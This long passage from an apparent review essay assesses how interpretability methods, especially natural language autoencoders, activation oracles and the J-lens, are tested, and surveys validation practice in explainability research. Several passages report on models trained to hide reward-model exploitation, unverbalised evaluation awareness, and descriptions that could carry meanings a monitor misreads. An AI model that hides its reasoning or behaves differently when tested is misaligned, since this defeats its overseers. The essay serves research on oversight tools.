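The problem with this test is that anyone who knows the text can answer the question. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which they first posted in September 2025, therefore ran an input-only control. They gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

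| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The idea behind the control was not new. Li and colleagues cite papers from 2017 and 2018 on similar problems with other language benchmarks.

A tie means the test can't show what the activations add, though the reader may still be using them. Li and colleagues next checked whether a reader could be recovering the text from the activations and then answering from the text. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave its output to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained reader.

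Li and colleagues also built a test that readers can't pass using the text alone. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, which included each person's country and favourite food, and used readers that had never seen the biographies. When the countries suited the names, the LatentQA reader got 72% of the countries right. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people before training the model. With invented names and invented facts, both readers scored zero on everything.

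This suggests that the readers had been guessing from the names. The zeros are harder to interpret because the activations may have contained little relevant information. A simple probe got only 18% to 38% right on a larger set of invented people, where each question had at most ten possible answers.

In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the biographies and the model under study had not. The readers still got between 12% and 50% right, about as many as when both models had learned the biographies. A faithful reader could get about 10% right by guessing among ten answers, although Li and colleagues argue that it would have scored zero. Most of the scores are well above 10%, so the readers' descriptions of the other model apparently drew on what the readers themselves had learned. All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

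### How a natural language autoencoder works

LatentQA and activation oracles need training questions with known answers. On 7 May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method from Anthropic that does not. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features:

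1. Researchers take an activation h from one layer of the model, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, receives h in a prompt, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes a description z, which consists of several short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
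4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions that lead to a better estimate earn more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be for someone who always guessed the average.

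The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, and early runs sometimes produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read the text up to the activation and was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at that point. Later in training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries.

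This first stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure, although Claude wrote the summaries without seeing any activations. A high FVE is also possible without any insight into the model. The reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so if the description quoted the original text, the reconstructor could recompute nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did see some quoting, but it can't account for all of the FVE, because they limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and also used texts longer than that.

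### The checks in the NLA paper

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. The scores improved during training, though on one classification task they rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, and they use the tasks only to compare NLAs with one another. They therefore don't report the input-only control, which Li and colleagues had published eight months earlier.

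But the researchers ran tests that earlier work on such readers often lacked. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

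Adding a direction that stands for "mouse" might make any model write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A more precise intervention is to replace the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5.

Another experiment avoids the first problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, which increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. The edited text never mentions odd answers, so the effect can't come from simply promoting a word. But the behaviour itself is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

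Other findings held up when researchers checked them with different methods. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported its own answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and an analysis of SAE features supported this.

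The paper also tests NLAs on a practical task, in which AI agents had to find the cause of odd behaviour in a version of Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the agents could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs brought no reliable improvement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours a tool that supplies such evidence.

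The verbaliser in this test was a copy of the deceptive model, so it had also learned about the biases and could have mentioned them from its own knowledge, the problem Li and colleagues had found. NLAs trained on a later layer provide evidence against this explanation, because they did not mention reward models, though they often named individual biases. Whether the description came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge may not matter much to an auditor, since the tool reveals what the model has learned either way, but it does matter for the claim that the description came from the activation.

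Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that more training doesn't reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they were about general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. The researchers recommend looking for themes and confirming them in some other way.

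### Identifying a state and describing it

Two papers from October 2026 argue that better reconstruction wouldn't solve this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two claims: that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, the second could be true, false or missing without changing the score.

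Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But these were all claims about the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that false claims on a related subject also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. They take this as a sign that reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject, and that truth helps only because true claims are usually the closest.

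The criticism matters most for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and marked the response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were marked as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were marked as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, and steering away lowered it.

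According to Šekrst and Geld, these results show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could represent a belief about being tested or an artificial style of prompt. An input-only control would be useful here as well, because a language model given the same prompt may also infer that it looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation.

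Denamganaï (2026) proves a related limitation in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which is that no reconstruction score can guarantee that descriptions mean what they appear to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "dog" and "cat" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. The reconstructions would not change, but people would misunderstand the descriptions. The same is true of any one-to-one rewriting that the reconstructor reverses.

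This doesn't show that real NLAs use such a code, and some evidence suggests that they mostly don't. In the original paper, translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them lowered the FVE only slightly. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

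Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a monitor, which could be a person or another language model, tell true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of things such as what the user wanted. It also wrote up to eight false versions of each account, changing one or two details. The monitor received an NLA description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account.

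A false version can give itself away by its wording, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from a different conversation. The result is a shuffled-evidence floor, the score that a monitor can reach without relevant evidence. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right description covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, for example, the gain is about 12%.

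A language model gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when it used the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it used the conversation itself. Other ways of reading the activation did no better. The gain was 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier activation. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation they came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen across several monitors.

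The comparison with the full conversation is harsh, because one activation can't be expected to hold every detail, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already warned against trusting details. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more worrying. Denamganaï ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without hints to find out whether a hint had caused the answer, which the conversation alone doesn't show. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

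### Recovering nearby text

The shortcut that Li and colleagues simulated is called text inversion. A reader reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. In the NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several models into activation oracles. Some had first gone through NLA training, while others had only learned to reproduce the words that came before an activation, which is text inversion. The second group was often about as good at answering questions, which is indirect evidence of how well text inversion can work.

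The clearest evidence that these methods can report more than the text contains comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026). In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, they fine-tuned copies of four models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave copies of the same model identical prompts, none containing any of the three words, and applied an NLA trained on the original model.

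The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was identical. The verbaliser's knowledge can't either, because the same verbaliser described all three copies and had never been trained on the secret. But a secret word is an easy target, because fine-tuning had made it unusually important to the model and it is much simpler to name than a motive or a plan.

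In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (July 2026) ran a smaller test on an activation oracle. Qwen3-8B usually recommends walking to a car wash 100 metres away, even though the car has to be there. Jo applied the oracle to activations from before the model had written its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, compared with 4 of 23 for unrelated texts. In eight cases the activations came from a passage that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" in five of them.

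The oracle was therefore not just copying nearby words. But it is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so if it recovered the question from the activations, it could have answered "walk" because it has the same tendency to give that answer. The results also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to the oracle. Even with the written recommendation included in the activations, the oracle found it in only 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model would give. It succeeded in 11 when Jo offered a choice between "walk" and "drive".

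Methods that describe activations in words can also omit information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting these oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, while one trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still detect the word inside the specialist oracle. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

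### The J-lens and the J-space

Two months after the NLA paper, Anthropic announced a more ambitious claim in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models keep a small set of concepts available to reason with and put into words, while most of their processing happens elsewhere. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

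Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't use a second language model. For each layer ℓ, it works out how a small change in an activation would change the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ at or after t

and then apply the model's normal output step to J_ℓh_ℓ. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because it filters out effects specific to one prompt.

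The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. The J-space is the set of all points that can be written as a sum of a few of these directions with positive coefficients. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), a later study that uses the method, sets the limit at 25 directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the exact number somewhat arbitrary.

They report similar qualitative results when they counted only effects on the current word, held the attention patterns fixed, or averaged over a different number of prompts. They also intervened on activations, for example by swapping the strengths of two words' directions while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When they suppressed the J-space, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-lens directions also interacted with more of the model's weights than other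 directions did.

The existence of J-space directions shows very little, because the calculation produces a direction for every token even in a network with random weights. A model that writes text also has to carry information about what it will write next, so a sceptic could object that any network trained to predict words would have something like a J-space. The argument for a workspace therefore has to rest on results that could have come out differently, such as the loss of reasoning. A small model that can't reason in several steps would be a good comparison. If it had the same few active words and the same division between layers, those features would not be evidence of a workspace for reasoning.

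Some of the scrutiny came before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their queries. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they found close similarities to the human workspace as well as limits to the comparison, and proposed further tests.

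The first independent test of a practical use came in November 2026. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in the J-space when a model recognises an evaluation. This is hard to check because nobody knows when a model has recognised one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026) therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard knowledge test and 14.8% of answers in real conversations. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5% to 94%.

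Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations with ten probes, 22 versions of the J-lens readout and activation oracles, but none did so reliably. The symbol is an imperfect label, since the model may have learned to attach it to anything that looks like an exam question. The researchers had also built all the tools on the original model, before it learned to use the symbol. The result counts against using these tools to detect evaluation awareness, but it doesn't test the claim about a workspace.

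### How long the tests took

| Claim | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A model can put activations into words (Patchscopes, January 2024) | Input-only control, September 2025 | One year and eight months |
| Editing an NLA description changes behaviour as expected (May 2026) | Steering, in the same paper | None |
| NLA descriptions contain more than the text | Identical prompts with different secret words, September 2026 | Four months |
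| NLA descriptions help to tell true accounts from false ones | Shuffled-evidence floors, October 2026 | Five months |
| The J-lens reveals unspoken evaluation awareness (July 2026) | The § symbol, November 2026 | Four months |

The first delay is only nine months if counted from LatentQA. All of these delays are shorter than the four years or more before the best-known tests of gradient heatmaps and attention weights. The 2026 tests also followed a shorter delay than most tests of SAEs. Anthropic's release of training code and NLAs for open models probably helped, since Denamganaï and Torrielli et al. both used those NLAs.

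The input-only control is an exception. It existed before NLAs did, but it is still missing for the descriptions of Claude's activations. In one version, a language model would write descriptions of the same length from the text alone, and a reconstructor would be trained on them. Its FVE could then be compared with the NLA's. The FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 from the first training stage gives a rough idea of the result, but the summaries used in that stage were not optimised for reconstruction.

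Researchers also have no general way to test whether NLA descriptions of a model's beliefs or reasons are correct. They can check single cases by steering, as with the rabbit, but only if they know which behaviour should change. They have no independent record of the suspicions or goals that an ordinary model may be hiding. A model trained like the one with the § symbol provides such a record, at least for evaluation awareness, but Donnelly and colleagues did not try an NLA on it.

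## Surveys and audits: how much published work is tested

The cases so far all come from published tests, so they can't show how much interpretability work goes untested. Several groups have collected papers and counted the tests in them. Most of these surveys cover explainable AI as a whole, a wider field that also includes models designed to be understandable from the start.

### The baseline up to 2020

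*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models, 33% offered only examples that looked convincing, while 58% measured the quality of the explanations and 22% ran a user study.

The review also lists which papers used each kind of test, out of a larger set of 361 that includes papers that only applied or evaluated existing methods. Five ran the weight-randomisation check, and three of those also ran the check with shuffled labels. Thirty-one used the older test of deleting or adding input features in order of importance, which Hooker and colleagues had found misleading unless the model is retrained.

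The comparison is a little unfair because Adebayo and colleagues published the randomisation checks in October 2018, too late for many of these papers, and the checks don't suit every type of explanation. But they do suit scores for the importance of input features, the most common type in the sample, so many more than five papers could have used them.

### Papers from 2023 and 2024

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method, about 17% propose a new metric for evaluating explanations, 56% claim to test faithfulness and 11% include a user study.

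The researchers checked only 25 of the more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. They checked roughly one answer per question, which is far too few to say how reliable the 56% is. That figure is fairly stable, though, ranging from 49% to 63% across the six conference years in the detailed results.

Some of the remaining 44% didn't need a test. About half of the 617 papers mainly study models that are interpretable by construction, such as short lists of rules, where the explanation is the model itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report how many of the other papers lack a test. Their 56% also can't be compared with the 58% from the earlier review, which included any measurement, even of how short an explanation was.

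The share of papers with a user study depends even more on how researchers count. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had tested their explanations on people. But the search did not include "user study", the usual name for such an experiment, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, and probably much too low. A user study also mostly shows whether people understand an explanation or find it useful, and they may find a false explanation just as clear as a true one.

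Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on trained models. To judge whether the explanations were correct, 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% had used sanity checks and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. The questionnaire described the sanity checks as "relevant to the problem domain", so they may have little in common with the randomisation checks that are also called sanity checks.

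Eight of the 34 respondents (23.5%) had not tested faithfulness. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and three were unsure. Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence about circuits or SAEs.

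### Why a claimed test may not be one that could fail

Moshkovitz and colleagues did not trust the language model in the 617-paper survey to judge whether a faithfulness test was meaningful, so it recorded only whether a paper *claims* to run one. This matters because a bad explanation can pass some common tests. A map of pure noise passes the weight-randomisation check, and SAE features from a random network can get high description scores. Lan and colleagues consider an explanation of a circuit unacceptable if it still holds after the labels or weights are randomised, but a paper can report a faithfulness score without checking this.

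Researchers can also choose which test to report when tests disagree. Suppose a useless method has an even chance of passing each of three independent tests. It will pass at least one of them seven times out of eight, and a paper that reports only that result will make the method look properly tested.

Experiments that intervene on a network have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and has the same effect as changing a quite different feature. Unless researchers say beforehand which behaviours should change and which should not, almost any effect can count as a success.

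Even a sound test may not support a claim as the paper words it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers on model internals with what the methods could establish. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supports. Typically, a paper used patching to show that some components affect a behaviour, then called them "the circuit", which implies that there is no other. In 12.4% of cases the gap was wider, as when a paper reported that a model "encodes" a property because a probe could predict it.

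The overall share fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues did not count phrases that may be mere convention. Language models did the coding and agreed with one another only moderately, and the 50 papers were not a random sample. The researchers warn that they measured wording, and that a finding can be correct even if its description overstates it.

### Ten mechanistic papers and their assumptions

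In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether papers say what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. One such assumption, which Makelov and colleagues showed can fail, is that a patch does not open a path the model normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, and one person coded each paper on four dimensions:

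| What the coder looked for | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract, with the grounds for it | None gave the grounds; two made an explicit causal claim and eight implied one |
| A statement of the assumptions in the main text | None had a section on them; six discussed them in part and four not at all |
| A test that could prove an assumption false | None had one; three partly examined what happens if an assumption fails |
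| A good score presented as causal evidence without separately stating the assumptions | Five did this, three did it in part and two did not |

Both papers that did well on the last dimension, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were written to show how such scores can mislead.

The zero in the third row needs some caution, because at least two of the ten papers ran tests that their claims could have failed. Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit and the one-layer SAE study by Bricken and colleagues both did this, but the coder gave each a "no", apparently because their tests do not address the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list. The audit also wrongly describes the one-layer study as a study of GPT-2, which is a reason to check the audit's individual codes before relying on them.

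Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. The coders again found no section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers presented a good score as causal evidence, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. Under the stricter rule for settling them, this was true of all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published criticism of patching has made researchers in that area more careful, but 13 abstracts are too few to establish this.

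### What SAE papers leave out when they report an ablation

Even when a paper includes a causal test, readers may not be able to tell how the researchers ran it. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) examined five papers that remove a single SAE feature and measure how much the model's output changes. A feature can be active at dozens or hundreds of tokens, so researchers have to choose where to measure, and they usually choose the token where the feature is most active. None of the five papers states a general rule for choosing the token, though one mentions a hand-picked token.

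The choice of token matters because a feature's most active token often differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs on the same model from the same starting point, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. On average, two SAEs agreed on the most active token for only 13.9% of features in one model and 11.3% in another, so the usual comparison mostly measures the same feature at different tokens. In that comparison, differences between SAEs in the effect of particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the first model and 11.9% in the second. When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, these shares fell to about zero and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% for the second model, so some of that drop depends on the rule.

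None of the five papers reports dividing the effect by the size of the change to the activation either. Removing a strongly active feature changes the activation more than removing a weak one, so its effect may be larger for that reason alone. In one of Noël's comparisons, rarely active features in a trained SAE had 0.68 times the effect of similar features in a random one before correcting for the size of the change, and 1.69 times after. The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the measure, so readers need to know which one a paper used.

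Five papers is a tiny sample, and Noël excluded four others because they measured something different. AI agents helped read the papers. Noël stresses that the audit covers only what the papers report, and that some researchers may have used these controls without reporting them. An earlier draft of Noël's own paper also left out how Noël chose the token, and its main conclusion did not hold under the corrected measurement.

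### Anecdotal validation in genomics

Biologists use interpretability methods to find which parts of a DNA sequence a model relies on, and they use the results to choose experiments. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, had Gemini 3 Flash code 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 98% of the coding. The search terms included "feature importance" and "attention mechanism", so interpretability was probably a side issue in many of the papers.

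Eighty-six percent of the papers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on judging whether the output made sense, and 2.81% tested the output in a laboratory. Most reported one to three cases where the explanation matched known biology, and typically did not say how many other cases the researchers had looked at.

To show what this can hide, Zhou and colleagues ran five methods on three models that predict whether a protein will attach to a stretch of DNA. They used five proteins, each of which recognises a short DNA pattern called a motif, and a database of motif locations. The methods often disagreed about which positions in the DNA mattered most. The most similar pair of rankings had an average correlation of 0.373. For the 20 most important positions, the highest overlap score was 0.494, which means that about 13 of the 20 were the same, because the score divides the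 number of shared positions by the number that appear on either list. Zhou and colleagues interpreted the score as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

The methods did reasonably well at finding the motif of the protein CTCF, which is long and distinctive. For two other proteins, the typical overlap with the true motif was only 0.2 to 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP it was close to zero. A paper about SP1 could still have shown impressive examples, because the benchmark contains 1,808 sequences with a known SP1 motif, and a method that found it in only 2% of them would yield about 36 successes to choose from.

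An explanation can miss the motif and still represent the model faithfully. SP1 attaches to DNA that is rich in the letters G and C, and a model might predict this well from the share of those letters alone. A faithful explanation of that model need not highlight the motif. Zhou and colleagues also masked the most important positions first to see how quickly the prediction changed, but for SP1 and TBP the predicted probability stayed high under all five methods' rankings. Those rankings could all have been bad, or the model might not have depended on any small set of positions. Either way, these explanations would have misled a biologist looking for the motif.

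### How long adoption takes

None of these studies measures the adoption lag directly. To do that, a study would have to pick one control, collect the papers that make the kind of claim it tests, and calculate what share ran it each year. The count of five papers out of 361 comes closest. It suggests an adoption lag of more than two years for the weight-randomisation check, which was still rare at the end of 2020. No later survey counted that check separately, and the 56% figure from 2023 and 2024 combines it with much weaker tests. The genomics figures cover 15 years at once, so they could hide a recent improvement.

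A better estimate would not cost much. Moshkovitz and colleagues could ask their language model, for each of the same 617 papers, whether the researchers also ran their method on a network with random weights. Joshi and colleagues estimate that their own coding, which used eight language models, cost about $139. Most of the work would be checking enough of the answers by hand.

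## Why tests tend to come after claims

Most of the controls in the case histories were easy to run. In December 2013, anyone who had drawn a gradient heatmap could have scrambled the network's weights and drawn it again, but nobody published that comparison until October 2018. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such delays, and two of them explain part of the record. A control has to fit the claim it tests, and nobody knows the right answer for a real network. Incentives probably matter too, but none of the surveys measured their effect. Proofs that several explanations can fit the same evidence help explain why arguments over a method go on for years, but not why the first test comes late.

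### A control has to fit the claim

A control removes what a claim is about and leaves everything else unchanged, so researchers can't fully specify it until they know the claim. For example, a probe for parts of speech and an SAE trained on the same activations need different controls. The researcher chooses the probe's labels in advance and can replace them with random ones, as Hewitt and Liang did, to see how much the probe can memorise. This control can't be used on an SAE, because it has no labels. The claim about an SAE is that its directions belong to the network, and one way to test this is to train a second SAE from a different starting point and compare their directions. Retraining a linear probe would reveal much less, because its training problem usually has a single best solution that every run ends up close to.

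Lin and Liu describe another test that makes sense only for SAEs. In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and features from the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features. So the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, affects what counts as a single feature.

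All this explains why a control rarely comes before a claim, but not why it comes years later. The 2017 papers that introduced Network Dissection and concept activation vectors both included controls designed for their own claims. The comparison with a random network also needs little adapting from one method to the next. Researchers had used it on probes and saliency maps by 2018, but nobody tried it on the description scores of SAEs in larger language models until January 2025.

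The explanation works better when a study's control tests a different claim. Goodfire published a demonstration in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". The model first has to work out that the riddle refers to Simba. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The comparison shows that the group matters, but it doesn't show that its neurons carry information about the film.

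Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found evidence for one of those two claims but not the other. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital from two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect. Those activations are nearly the same for every question, so although the model's performance depends on these neurons, there is no sign that they encode which city is right.

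Yavuz used different neurons from Goodfire's, and in a second experiment with riddles like the one about Scar, the selected neurons did react to values from other riddles. Goodfire's neurons may therefore pass the stricter test. Researchers had been replacing activations with values from other inputs for years, but someone still had to notice that this claim needed to be tested that way.

### Nobody knows the right answer

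Researchers can check an image classifier against labelled photographs, but they have no such labels for what the parts of GPT-2 do. They have to test explanations indirectly, and those tests can give conflicting results. Gradient maps, for example, passed the weight-randomisation check but did badly in remove and retrain. There was no correct map to compare them with, and in 2021 and 2022 researchers were still arguing about whether the weight-randomisation check was sound. Without known answers to compare against, there is also still no general way to check a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of a model's beliefs.

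But many useful controls don't require a known answer for the trained network. Training has put nothing into a network with random weights, so a method that finds something learned there has a problem. The lack of known answers is a good explanation for why the most ambitious claims remain untested, but it doesn't explain well why nearly five years passed before anyone published a heatmap of a network with scrambled weights.

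### Rewards for new methods and striking examples

Leavitt and Morcos blamed the field's habits. They listed hypotheses that no result could refute, the appeal of pictures, methods that nobody had verified, too little measurement and too few experiments with users. They thought pictures made the other problems worse, because a vivid heatmap makes people feel they understand the network whether or not the heatmap is faithful to it. Researchers who judge results by eye can also pick the examples that suit them, sometimes without noticing.

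Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field developed methods before it had agreed on what explanations are for or how to judge them. Only 11% of the papers they surveyed formally defined what an explanation should achieve. When they asked 34 practitioners why they had chosen a method, 52.9% mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% its popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research behind it. With so few respondents these figures are rough, but they suggest that researchers gain few users by testing a method more thoroughly.

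Criticism may also carry less weight when it comes from outside a research movement. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, recalls in notes to the song *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that most negative evaluations of SAEs had little influence until prominent people within the SAE movement began to criticise them. Potts also estimates that the computing power to train Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, which is more than many groups could afford for a full repetition. Potts has a stake in the debate, having helped to create AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods.

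Incentives could explain why so many papers propose new methods, but a young field would produce many new methods even without special rewards. Some researchers have also published results that made their own work look worse. Bricken and colleagues reported that a shuffled network got higher description scores than the trained one, and Cammarata withdrew the standard reading of the car circuit. The incentive explanation remains a plausible conjecture until someone measures the effect of incentives by comparing conferences or periods with different publication rules.

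### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher tests many hypotheses without correcting for it.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example because the researcher is looking for one direction and the network stores the property in a more complicated way.
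- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** for instance, a paper shows that a property is decodable and concludes that the network computes it.

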